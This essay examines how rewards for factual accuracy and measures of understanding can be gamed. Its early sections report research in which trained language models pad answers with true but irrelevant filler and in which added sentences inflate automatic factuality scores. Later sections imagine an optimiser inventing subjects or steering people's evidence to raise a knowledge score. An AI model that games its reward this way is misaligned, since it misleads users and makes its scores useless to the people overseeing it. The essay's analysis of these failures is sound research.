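| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, detail weight 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, detail weight 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Of all these models, the one trained for precision and detail had the highest precision, and it made far more supported claims than the original. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers little more than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Replacing the detail reward with the judge's raised the win rate to 54.4%. Adding the detail reward back lowered the win rate, and with the larger weight the answers lost more often than they won.

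This is better evidence than the biographies that trivial or off-topic truths turn up when a model is optimized for a score, because nobody had shown this model how to pad. But no human readers checked the results, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. The win rate is based only on GPT-4o's judgments, which may reflect something besides the padding, such as the style of the answers.

It is also surprising that the judge helped as much as it did, because its approval added only 0.1. Suppose an answer that tries to describe Wildes makes 20 claims, 12 of them supported. It earns 12/21, or about 0.57, for precision, and 0.67 if the judge approves. An answer with one true claim about Wildes and 30 about immigration law earns 31/32, or about 0.97, without the judge's approval. The judge probably mattered most when several answers to a question had similar precision, so that 0.1 was enough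 to decide between them.

These scores rate texts, and nobody measured what readers learned from them. The two kinds of padding differ in whether they can add knowledge. Somebody who reads that Adil Rami is a person gains no new belief, so the statement adds no knowledge even under a theory that counts every justified true belief. The fault is in the score, as it was when pupils memorised leaked quiz answers. But somebody who asks about Wildes and reads thirty facts about immigration law may well learn thirty things. Under a theory that simply counts knowledge, that would be a good result, even though they didn't get what they asked for.

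### Deciding what belongs in an answer

Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including the one from Meta. They call claims that are true but don't address the question "filler claims". When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one of their models wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. The answer scored 0 for relevance but 0.93 for factuality, on a scale that stops just short of 1. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84 for factuality.

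Both answers came from a first training run that left out the judge's part of the reward. Adding it in a second run brought no measurable benefit. In both runs, biographies with more filler tended to earn higher rewards.

That doesn't mean the training caused the filler. Their budget covered only about a tenth of the original training for the Meta method, and the reward hardly moved. Filler was common in the long answers of every method they tried, appearing in 178 to 223 of 490 biographies, and the model trained with the Meta reward was at the low end of that range. So filler raises the reward, but we can't tell from this short run how much of it a model would learn to produce after full training. The run also doesn't refute the gains that Chen and colleagues report. Luo and colleagues, who also trained models with a VeriScore reward, got mixed results. On their tests, the average score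 of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.51 to 67.95, while that of Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size, fell from 65.63 to 65.16.

A language model could remove filler before the score is calculated. When Amatya and colleagues did this, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand without seeing the model's decisions. Where the two agreed with each other, they also agreed with the model on 99% of the claims it had kept as relevant, but on only 55% of those it had removed. A score with this filter would give no credit for many claims that people think belong in the answer, and a model trained on it would learn to write what the filter keeps.

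Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) tried to grade claims by importance in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*. In their example, a long answer about how many planets are in the solar system can wrongly give the number as nine and still score well if everything else is right, because the number is only one claim among many. In their tests, making the most important fact in an answer false lowered its FActScore by only about 5 to 7%. To address this, they have a language model label each claim as vital, okay or less important, and then look at the vital ones separately.

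In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) start from the facts an answer should include rather than the claims it makes. They collect these facts from outside sources and have a language model rate each from 1 to 5 for how relevant it is to the question and how central it is to the topic. An answer gets more credit for covering facts with high ratings, and truisms and filler earn nothing unless they are on the list. The results can differ greatly from precision, the share of an answer's claims that the sources support. On one set of questions, the sources supported 33.4% of the claims made by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, but its answers covered only 7.2% of the listed facts when all facts were weighted equally.

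Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, found that rewards based on FActScore led models to trade coverage for precision, so they added a reward for covering a checklist of facts. To make the checklist, they had the original model answer each question eight times, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and minor items. Preparing the checklist before training saves a lot of time, but it can't include facts that the original model never mentions, even important ones.

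Rewarding coverage alone can also lead to reward hacking. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes this in models trained to satisfy a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. Its solution is to add back a stricter form of precision, which requires each part of an answer to be both correct and necessary. A language model decides what is correct, and the rubric is the basis for deciding what is necessary.

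Nearly all these repairs rely at some point on a language model's judgement, which can be gamed. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, studied programs that check whether a summary agrees with its source. They added sentences with no factual content to the summaries, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." With one program, AlignScore, this raised the score of a claim about the release of the PlayStation 4 from 0.33 to 0.76. They picked that example because it was striking, but for several of the programs, added phrases still raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting real errors did.

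When simply asked to rate the summaries, GPT-4o-mini was much harder to fool, but it sometimes relied on its prior knowledge instead of the source. When the source contradicted well-known facts, it rated the summary that disagreed with the source above the one that agreed in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the source was accurate. That error is small for most purposes, and a general language model seems to be the better judge of the two.

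Even a perfect judge of relevance would only check whether an answer fits the question. If somebody asks how many blades of grass are on a lawn, the correct number is well supported, surprising and exactly what they asked for.

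## Hurka's diagrams for scoring depth and explanatory importance

A scorer who wants to rank the number of blades of grass on a lawn below a law of physics has to compare the two truths themselves, regardless of the question asked. Ross's preference for general principles over isolated facts offers a way to do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought a principle was better to know the more facts it explains or could explain. For example, the principle that water expands as it freezes explains burst pipes, floating ice and cracked rocks, while the fact that a pipe burst in Leeds last January explains only the water damage it caused.

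Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, finds similar ideas in many writers on knowledge. For them, the most valuable knowledge covers a large stretch of space and time and many objects, and explains many other things the person knows. A scientist who uses an abstract law to explain particular events has knowledge of this kind. But a truth can cover a lot without explaining much, or the reverse.

### A pond north of Toronto

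In his second lecture at the University of Oxford, Hurka says that Ross conflated a principle's power to explain with a person's use of it to explain things. That power depends only on the principle, so a student who has memorised the law of gravity but never used it already knows something that could explain the tides. But Ross also wanted people to build what he called a system by tracing facts back to their grounds, and the student has no system until she has done some explaining.

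Hurka therefore separates intrinsic generality from relative generality. A truth's intrinsic generality is how much of the world it is about, in space, time and number of objects. Its relative generality is how many other truths a person has used it to explain, and so to understand. The blade count scores low on both, since it is about one lawn at one time and explains nothing. The student's law has enormous intrinsic generality but, so far, no relative generality.

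Conversely, facts about a narrow subject can explain one another. On a hike in a park north of Toronto, Hurka came to a pond where university biologists were studying turtles. They would have known how changes in the water temperature affected the population of each species. A historian who sees how a single battle or court ruling led to a great many later events is in a similar position.

Hurka gives two reasons for valuing generality. One is that achieving it takes rational powers that other animals lack, whether a person is thinking about the distant past or working out why the turtles are dying. The other is that knowledge matches the mind to the world, and knowing a truth about more of the world matches the mind to more of it. If explanatory connections are part of the world, someone who misses them has left something out. This seems true of a householder who knows that the pipe burst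 and that the night was freezing but has never connected the two.

Hurka is fairly confident that intrinsic generality matters but not sure how much, and he thinks relative generality may matter more. His diagrams are about relative generality.

### Seven truths in three arrangements

In each diagram, a dot stands for a truth that a person knows. A line between two dots means that the person knows how the upper truth explains the lower one. Each truth is worth one unit in itself, plus one unit for every other truth the person has used it to explain.

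Suppose there are seven truths to know about a pond. The spring was warm. The algae bloomed early, and the insects hatched early. The water is murky, and its oxygen runs low at night. The frogs are fat, and swallows fly overhead.

A visitor who notices all seven facts but connects none of them has seven units. If he then learns that the warm spring caused the other six, but none of the steps in between, those six are still worth one unit each. The fact about the spring is now worth seven, one for itself and six for what it explains, so his total is 13.

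A biologist knows that the warm spring explains the bloom and the hatch, that the bloom explains the murky water and the low oxygen, and that the hatch explains the frogs and the swallows. The four truths at the bottom have one unit each. The bloom and the hatch have three each, because each explains two others. The warm spring has seven again, because it explains all six, four of them through the bloom or the hatch. The biologist's total is 4 + 6 + 7 = 17.

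So the same seven truths are worth 7, 13 or 17 units depending on how the person connects them. A quicker way to get the total is to add the number of truths to the number of pairs in which one truth explains the other. The biologist has seven truths and ten such pairs, which makes 17.

Hurka gives the extra units to the truths that explain others, but says that giving them to the truths explained, or to the whole body of knowledge, would produce the same total. He leans towards counting only what a truth helps someone understand at the time, so explanations they gave years ago and have since forgotten add nothing. He attaches no importance to the particular numbers, which come from the simplest rule he could think of, so a fair criticism can't depend on them.

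### Hurka's refinements

The value of intrinsic generality needs a limit. Without one, a law about every atom in the universe might be worth 10^80 times as much as a truth about a single atom, and anyone who knew one law of physics would have little reason to learn anything else. Hurka says that each extension must add less value than the one before, up to some maximum. Suppose the first tenfold increase in the number of objects adds one point, the next adds half a point, the next a quarter, and so on. A truth about a million objects then gets 1.97 points, and no truth can reach two.

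Hurka also wants to give more credit for explaining different sorts of things. Newton used the same principles to explain how objects fall on Earth and how planets go round the sun, which people had thought of as separate subjects. That was more illuminating than another explanation of a falling object would have been. Hurka therefore uses the same kinds of truth that he uses to deal with logical equivalents, and says that a truth has more relative generality if the truths it explains belong to more kinds.

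Hurka also finds it plausible that more precise knowledge is better. On this view, it is better to know that falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared than to know only that the figure is between 8 and 12. Perhaps a student who knows the precise figure simply knows more truths, since she also knows that it lies between 8.5 and 11.5, between 9 and 11, and so on. Hurka doesn't rely on this argument. It has the problem that any precise measurement would add endless truths to a person's knowledge. Even without that argument, precision alone would make an exact count of 1,204,377 blades of grass better than an estimate of about a million.

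Hurka's last refinement concerns mistakes. Suppose the biologist believes the spring was warm, but it was cold. If she had no good grounds for her belief, it adds nothing, and the six truths below it keep their ten units. If she had relied on reputable weather records that happened to be wrong, her belief is false but justified, and Hurka supposes, for illustration, that such a belief has half the value of knowledge. It gets 0.5 for itself and 0.5 for each of the six truths it seems to explain, or 3.5 in all, which brings her total to 13.5. If a belief that she explains with it is also justified but false, the credit for explaining that one falls to 0.25.

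Hurka does not calculate the total if all seven beliefs are justified and false, but his figures give 7 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.25 = 6 units, close to the visitor's seven for unconnected knowledge. If the biologist's pattern, in which each belief directly explains two more, is extended to ten levels, it contains 1,023 beliefs. If all of them are justified and false, they are worth 2,560 units, whereas 1,023 unconnected pieces of knowledge are worth 1,023.

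That may be the right verdict on the astronomers who worked out the planets' motions with the Earth at the centre. They had evidence and an impressive system, and one might well prefer their state of mind to a memory full of telephone numbers. The same verdict is more worrying in a knowledge target, because an optimiser that controlled people's evidence could raise the score by giving them good reasons to believe an elaborate falsehood. Giving justified false beliefs less than half value would make this harder, but it would also give the astronomers less credit.

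### A row of dominoes

In a chain, each truth explains all the truths below it. Hurka's lecture doesn't apply the simple rule to this case, but under that rule the bottom truth in a chain of seven has one unit, the next has two, and so on up to seven, for a total of 28. A chain of n truths has 1 + 2 + … + n units, or n(n + 1)/2.

| Arrangement | 7 truths | 1,023 truths |
|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | 7 | 1,023 |
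| One truth explains all the others | 13 | 2,045 |
| Each truth explains two more directly, as with the biologist | 17 | 9,217 |
| A single chain | 28 | 523,776 |

Changing the numbers does not help, because any rule that adds the same amount for each truth explained will rank the chain highest, however small the amount. In a chain, one of any two truths explains the other, so no arrangement of the same number of truths can contain more explanations unless some of them are circular.

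Chains are also easy to get. If someone stands 1,023 dominoes in a row and pushes the first, anybody who watches can learn that each domino fell, and that it fell because the ones before it did. By the simple rule, this knowledge is worth more than fifty times as much as a biologist's ten-level understanding of 1,023 facts about a pond.

Even a process without separate parts can yield a long chain of truths. If a ball flies for one second before breaking a window, someone can learn a chain of ten truths about where it was, worth 55 units, or a chain of a thousand, worth 500,500. The score therefore depends on where one truth stops and the next begins, which Treanor doubted anyone could say.

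One repair would be to count only direct explanations, so that each domino counts as explaining only the next one. The chain of seven would then drop to 13. But the biologist's score would also drop, from 17 to 13, because she too has seven truths and six direct explanations. The visitor who knew only that the spring was behind everything also has 13, so the rule would no longer reward depth, which was its purpose.

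A compromise would be to give full credit for a direct explanation, half for one that takes two steps, a quarter for three, and so on. The chain of 1,023 then gets about 3,065 units and the biologist's arrangement about 3,049, so the dominoes have almost no advantage. But this discount falls most heavily on the principles that Ross prized, since fundamental laws often explain things through many intermediate steps. The truth at the top of the ten-level arrangement goes from 1,023 units to 19. (The first domino does worse, ending up with slightly less than three.)

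Hurka can already answer the domino case another way, by counting the kinds of truth that a truth explains. The falls are all of one kind, so if a truth gets one extra unit for each kind it explains, every domino except the last has two units, and a chain of seven has 13. The biologist still has 17 as long as algae, insects, water, oxygen, frogs and swallows count as different kinds. This gives a good result without penalizing fundamental laws.

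It does less well with a varied chain. Suppose a spoon fell off a kitchen table. The noise made the dog bolt, the dog knocked over a lamp, the lamp blew a fuse, the electric clock stopped, the man upstairs missed his train, and the firm due to interview him hired somebody else. These seven truths are about cutlery, animals, furniture, wiring, clocks, travel and employment. Each helps to explain all the later ones, so the chain gets the full 28.

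Hurka might accept this, because his historian traces later events back to a battle, and the story of the spoon is history on a small scale. But somebody else might have used the law of gravity to explain why apples fall, why the Moon goes round the Earth, why there are tides, why Halley's comet comes back, why the planets move as they do and why the Earth is round. That person knows one truth that explains six others, and gets 13. Knowing about gravity would score higher only if the law's intrinsic generality were worth more than 15 extra units, and that bonus has an upper limit.

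A physicist will use the law to explain far more than six things, but household stories can also get longer, and their scores rise faster as they do. A chain of a hundred varied events has 5,050 units, and a law would have to explain more than 2,500 other truths to match it. An assistant trying to raise someone's score could search her diary for accidents that led to other accidents and tell her about them in order.

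### Laws joined by "and"

The explanations so far have at least been real. The woman with ten unrelated facts about her street could score even higher if deducing one truth from another counted as explaining it. The longest of her 1,023 truths joins all ten facts with "and". It doesn't follow from any shorter truth, but all the others follow from it, and further truths follow from many of those. Under the simple rule, her ten facts would be worth 58,025 units.

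Hurka can reply that deduction isn't enough to explain a fact. "The baker's door is green and the bus stops outside number 12" implies that the door is green, but doesn't explain why. This reply is correct, and his lecture asks for explanation throughout. But a scorer then needs to know what an explanation is, which philosophers of science have found hard to define.

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim noticed the difficulty in 1948. Kepler's laws describe the orbits of the planets, and Boyle's law describes how the volume of a gas changes with pressure. Someone could join the two into one law and deduce Kepler's laws from it, but this would not explain the orbits. The credit for diversity makes such a law more attractive because it seems to explain truths about both planets and gases, which superficially resembles Newton's explanation of both apples and planets.

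In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), Michael Friedman tried to say what the difference is. He thought that science increases understanding by reducing the number of separate things people have to accept without explanation. For example, physicists can derive several laws about gases from the idea that gases consist of molecules obeying the laws of mechanics, so they no longer have to accept each gas law separately. Joining laws with "and" reduces the number of sentences but not the number of things to accept. Friedman therefore counted a law as more than one if it can be split into parts and people could have enough evidence to accept any one part without having enough to accept the whole. Kepler's laws joined to Boyle's law count as more than one, because someone can have excellent evidence about orbits and none about gases.

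However, the law of gravity seems to split too. Someone who drops weights from a tower may have enough evidence for a law about objects near the Earth without having enough for one about the planets. Philip Kitcher also argued in *Explanation, Conjunction, and Unification* (1976) that under Friedman's definition, only a law that doesn't split can explain anything, although scientists often need several laws together. To explain why air cools as it expands and pushes on its surroundings, for example, they use both the conservation of energy and a law about gases.

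In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument rather than laws. A pattern is a template for explanations, with gaps and instructions for filling them. An evolutionary biologist might use one template to explain both the beaks of finches and the colours of moths, filling in a different trait and advantage each time. On Kitcher's view, science unifies what people know by using a few patterns to derive many conclusions.

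Kitcher called unification spurious when it comes from a pattern that is too easy to use. In one example he considered, the premises are that God wants something to be so and that whatever God wants is so, and the conclusion is that it is so. Any sentence can fill the gap, so this one pattern can be used to derive everything. His test is whether someone could relax the instructions for filling a pattern's gaps, keep its general form, and derive any sentence they liked, in which case the form doesn't restrict what can be concluded.

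Hurka's measure itself gives some protection against empty explanations. A person who attributes everything to fate has a belief at the top of a very large diagram, but the belief adds nothing if it is false and she has no good grounds for it. The measure doesn't give this protection when the empty explanation is true. "It happened because conditions were right for it" is true of tides, mouldy bread and barking dogs, and somebody who says it about a thousand different events has, in a sense, used one truth to explain a thousand others of many kinds. Kitcher's test would help to exclude this explanation, but a designer would need to add it, or something like it, to the diagrams.

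### The taxes of an imaginary country

Hurka calls his measures formal, meaning that they depend on how far a truth extends and how it relates to other truths, not on what it is about. Moore (2024), in *Event Summary*, describes formal generality as the only criterion of significance in the lectures. Hurka rejects Aristotle's suggestion that the best knowledge is knowledge of the best things, namely the unchanging divine substances, and points out that understanding pleasure is no better in itself than understanding pain. He also thinks understanding can be worthwhile without being about something grand, and his examples include a friend's personality, car engines and the popular music of the 1960s.

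This view is attractive and avoids a lot of snobbery, but it also lets an optimiser make up the subject. Suppose an assistant writes a tax code for a country that doesn't exist. Its most general principle is that the state should tax land according to its use. Two broad rules follow, one for land that produces food and one for all other land. Each leads to two narrower rules, and so on until there are ten levels. The bottom level contains 512 particular cases, such as that of a beekeeper who owns a meadow and pays half the usual rate. A person who studies the code can know all this and how each rule explains the ones below it, which gives her 9,217 units.

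The tax code exists as a document, and its rules about food and honey are the real reason the beekeeper pays half under it. The code therefore avoids an objection one might raise about invented worlds, that nothing in them really explains anything else. In a novel, a marriage may lead to a war, but the real reason the book contains a war is that the author put one in.

The imaginary country is also a more convenient subject than the pond. Data on real ponds have gaps and exceptions, and animals can behave unexpectedly, so biologists may spend years confirming a single line in the diagram. In an afternoon, the assistant can give its country as many levels as it likes and make them easy to learn. If it needs more kinds, it can add fisheries law, a system of inheritance and rules for electing the harbour master. An optimiser would therefore always have a reason to prefer invented subjects to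 real ones.

Hurka can grant that such knowledge has some value. In the same lecture he defends golf and chess, in which people pursue trivial goals by difficult means, and he doesn't think someone who masters chess has wasted their life. Most people would probably see something admirable in a person who has mastered an intricate invented system. It is much harder to accept that she is as well off in knowledge as a biologist whose diagram has the same shape.

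Intrinsic generality could separate them, but only slightly, because the tax code applies to no actual land and the biologists' pond is small. Hurka made a more promising suggestion in his third lecture, according to Moore. He proposed that self-knowledge may have special value, and that this might extend to explanations of one's relationships, community and species. Knowledge of imaginary taxes would get no extra credit, but neither would much of physics and mathematics. The measure would also no longer be formal, since it would depend on what the knowledge is about.

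### The Atlantic and the rock pool

Antti Kauppinen, a philosopher who also thinks that understanding makes a life go better, would drop intrinsic generality. In *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason* (2022), he says that knowing how much salt there is in the Atlantic is no better for him than knowing how much there is in a rock pool in West Cork. The Atlantic is far larger, but each truth gives a single figure for the saltiness of some water, and for most people neither figure explains anything.

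Hurka could reply that the Atlantic figure is better by too little to notice. He is unsure how much weight intrinsic generality has, and he thinks its value levels off as a truth extends further. He could add that both facts look dull because the example isolates them from everything else. An oceanographer who uses the saltiness of the Atlantic to explain currents has knowledge that anyone would readily prefer.

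But in that case the added value comes from what the figure explains. Rain dilutes the water in the rock pool and sunshine concentrates it, and a biologist might also use those changes to explain which animals survive there. Her figure for the pool would then be worth more than an isolated figure for an ocean. To defend intrinsic generality, Hurka needs a pair of truths that explain equally little, but where the more extensive one still seems clearly better to know.

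Some very extensive truths make this look unlikely. "Nothing that has ever existed is both a teapot and an elephant" is about everything, everywhere, at all times, yet knowing it seems worth no more than knowing a count of blades of grass. Hurka also suggests that knowing particular facts about remote places and times, such as an event in ancient Rome or the chemical composition of a distant star, may have a similar value. Most people find those facts more interesting than local trivia, perhaps because they expect to learn something about how Romans lived from a fact about Rome. The number of pebbles in a Roman ditch would be a better test, and it is hard to see why knowing that should be worth more than knowing the number in a ditch nearby.

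Kauppinen keeps something close to relative generality. He thinks what matters is competently grasping a subject that is fundamental enough to contribute to a coherent explanatory model of what there is. One subject can be more fundamental than another because truths about the second hold in virtue of truths about the first, or because grasping the first lets a person explain more. In his example, human biology is more fundamental than baseball because facts about human bodies help to explain baseball's rules and why certain players do well, but baseball does not explain human biology. Unlike Hurka, he doesn't require a person to have drawn, or even to believe, all the conclusions that her grasp of a subject would allow her to explain.

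Kauppinen thinks that knowledge from perception or from other people's word has no value in itself for a person's well-being unless it is part of understanding a fundamental enough subject. The forty blade counts would therefore leave the woman's score for her street at zero, and counting more lawns would not raise it. This view also gives a reason to rank the pond above the imaginary taxes, because what biologists learn about oxygen and algae bears on other living things, whereas the rule about honey explains nothing outside the code.

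A designer would still have to decide how fundamental is enough, and any cutoff would bring back the problem with thresholds. Kauppinen admits that the idea is hard to quantify. He asks whether physics is one subject, or whether astrophysics, planetary physics and the physics of Mars are subjects too, and how many truths there are about any of them. He also grants that grasping even unimportant matters can involve some excellence of reason, so the expert on imaginary taxes may still deserve some credit.

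His notion of grasping a subject requires more than a diagram. Someone who understands car engines can work out what would have happened to the flow of fuel if the choke had opened fully, even if nobody has told her. Someone who had only memorised the diagram, including its lines, could not. The tax expert, however, could easily work out what the beekeeper would owe if he sold the bees and kept goats.

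## Mathematics in 2026 and the case for valuing understanding

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mattered a great deal to mathematicians, but hardly anybody could follow the proofs. The tax expert, by contrast, has a firm grasp of a subject that hardly matters.

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for flowing liquids and gases always have smooth solutions. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, issued a protest. One of them, Terence Tao, posted it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier, according to Howlett's *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) ask whether mathematics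 is now close to being "solved", as many people say chess is.

### A proxy that used to work

The medallists say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of mathematics, "conceptual understanding and insight". It used to be a good proxy because solving a famous problem took new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the work, ideally until a student could learn it from a textbook. Now AI companies can rush to announce solutions before anyone has picked out the new ideas or credited the earlier work behind them. The medallists fear that a flood of true-or-false verdicts will damage the conditions in which new ideas develop.

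Peter Scholze, who also signed, had made the central point in June when he praised the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement of shared principles, and said that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding (quoted in Universiteit Leiden, 2026).

The medallists are also concerned about students, because supervisors often choose problems for the skills students will develop by working on them. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. He recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11, starting with cubes. He wrote down the gaps between consecutive cubes, hoping to see why none of them is itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are both 6. He found a similar pattern for every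 power. He never proved the theorem, but when a teacher later introduced difference sequences, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have. If a machine had given him the proof, he would have known that the theorem was true, but he would not have spent the hours that taught him this.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest essay on Tao's blog, that nobody can acquire deep understanding passively, however good the teacher. Cohn's example of what happens without such understanding is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about whole numbers a, b and c where a + b = c. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, it has had little impact because other mathematicians have not managed to follow it. Cohn thinks AI proofs often have a milder form of the same fault. They may be correct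 and contain new ideas, but they are cryptic and needlessly complicated.

Much of Cohn's case is practical. He says that people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to ask about it, so nobody can give them useful answers while withholding the explanations. That would be a good reason to want understanding even if it had no value in itself.

### Four replies

Gowers did not sign the declaration, because he thinks it gives one kind of mathematician too much authority. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others seek understanding so that they can solve problems, and he doesn't think either group has the wrong temperament. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't support measuring progress by counting theorems, since a mathematician who loves solving problems gets little satisfaction from hearing that a machine has solved them.

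Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding changes over time. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also points out that finding longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and that nobody regrets being able to look it up on a GPS receiver.

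The longitude comparison works for people who want a theorem in order to use it, as sailors want their position in order to get somewhere. For them, a machine's confirmation that the theorem is true may be enough. The comparison is less convincing for people who want to know why the theorem is true. The comparison with finite groups is closer, but each part of that argument came from someone who could explain it to a colleague.

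In the other response on the same page, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, fully agrees that understanding matters more than results, but asks why mathematicians blame machines for producing results when their own departments have always counted papers. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, says more bluntly that mathematicians have not looked after students and ideas with the care the medallists describe. If Doğan and Pachter are right, mathematics had a poor target for increasing knowledge long before AI. The target was tolerable because writing a paper usually required some understanding of its contents.

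### A video with every paper

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, could no longer assume that. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools make it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. The 2025 and 2026 conferences each received about 800 papers. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and the list STOC posted contains 1,665.

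STOC's *Call for Papers* sets out the new rules, which the organisers call experiments. No author may appear on more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and every listed author must be human. Authors may use AI, but must disclose any substantial use. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which one of them explains the work.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* says the video should provide evidence that the authors understand their paper. Authors may use AI to help with the slides and organisation, but a listed author has to appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits.

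The cap limits how much each author can submit, and the video tests whether they can explain a proof, which a count of theorems doesn't measure. Someone who understands a proof can fairly easily explain it for twenty minutes, but an author who doesn't can still learn a script written by an AI system, and nobody can interrupt a recording. The organisers worried about speakers who couldn't answer basic questions, and a video doesn't show whether they can. Live questions would be a better test. If one member of the 99-person committee questioned each paper's authors for half an hour, the work would take about eight hours per member, although this estimate leaves out the difficulty of matching papers with the right experts.

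### What a reader gets from the Riemann proof

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which many people considered the most important open problem in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, having found that the irregular pattern of the prime numbers depends on the points where a formula now called the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis is that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these points lie on a single line.

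According to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), the proof consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean checks whether every step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a group of independent mathematicians had run several such checkers on the code by the next day and confirmed that all the steps were valid.

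Someone who learns only that the hypothesis is true gains quite a lot. Near a large number t, roughly one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln t for every whole number t from 2 to x therefore gives an estimate of how many primes there are up to x. In 1976, Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, the standard version of this estimate is wrong by less than

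√x × ln x / 8π

for every x from 2,657 upwards. Take x to be 10^100, a 1 followed by a hundred zeros. The estimate is about 4.36 × 10^97 primes, and the error is less than 9.2 × 10^50. So roughly the first 46 of the estimate's 98 digits are right, and readers no longer have to add "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

Computer scientists gain something similar. Also in 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could show that it always works only by assuming a broader version of the hypothesis. Alpöge proved that version too, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes. Anyone who runs the test can now trust the answer without having read a line of the proof. (Since 2002 there has also been a slower test that needs no such assumption.)

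Readers don't learn why the primes behave like this. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at five minutes a page, eight hours a day, would take about seven years. A reader who finished might still not know which ideas were essential, or whether they would help with any other problem.

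A count of true beliefs would hardly have changed in November, because many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, which Riemann had called "very probable". A count of justified true beliefs might have risen by one for each person who learned of the proof, as it does when somebody learns the number of blades of grass on a lawn. Hurka's measure of intrinsic generality would give extra credit because the theorem is about infinitely many primes, but somebody who had read only the headline would get all of that credit.

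### Why grasping a subject might be good for a person

Kauppinen denies that knowing the headline is in itself good for the reader. Unlike most list theorists, he tries to derive this claim from an account of what makes any life go well.

Kauppinen begins with children whom a cult or a totalitarian state keeps in ignorance. They may be happy, and by luck they may even grow up to achieve worthwhile aims, but he thinks their lives still lack something important. A list theorist can say that it is knowledge, but then has to explain why beliefs fall short when they are trivial, isolated or true only by luck. He thinks that without a single explanation for all these cases, we end up relying on a jumble of intuitions.

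His explanation is a form of perfectionism, the view that a life goes well for someone when they flourish as the kind of being they are. Traditional perfectionists based flourishing on human nature. Kauppinen objects that modern biologists have no use for the idea of a human essence, and that being a good example of a human being is not the same as having a life that is good for you. He bases flourishing instead on the capacities that define who a person is, which in adults include reason and the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant feelings. On his view, people flourish when they use these capacities successfully, as judged by standards built into the capacities themselves.

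Someone who steps outside and sees that it is raining gains a true belief with little or no reasoning. People who reason about something, Kauppinen says, are trying to find out why it is true and how it fits with their other beliefs. Complete success in reasoning about the world would be a competent grasp of fundamental enough subjects, joined into a model that lets a person make predictions and explain why things happen. The newspaper reader has made almost no progress towards this, while a number theorist who extracted a clear idea from the 17.4 million lines would have made a lot.

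This is more of an argument than most list theories provide, but it depends on a demanding view of what reasoning is for. Suppose a woman works out from a timetable and a stopped clock that she has missed the last train. She has reasoned well and found out what she wanted to know. It would be odd to say her reasoning fell short because she lacks a unified model of the railway. Kauppinen distinguishes a person's own goal, such as finding out about the train, from the formal aim of reason. He allows that people can realise that aim to different degrees, so he can say that she has succeeded a little. But then even knowledge of a single fact seems to have a little value, at least when someone has reasoned their way to it.

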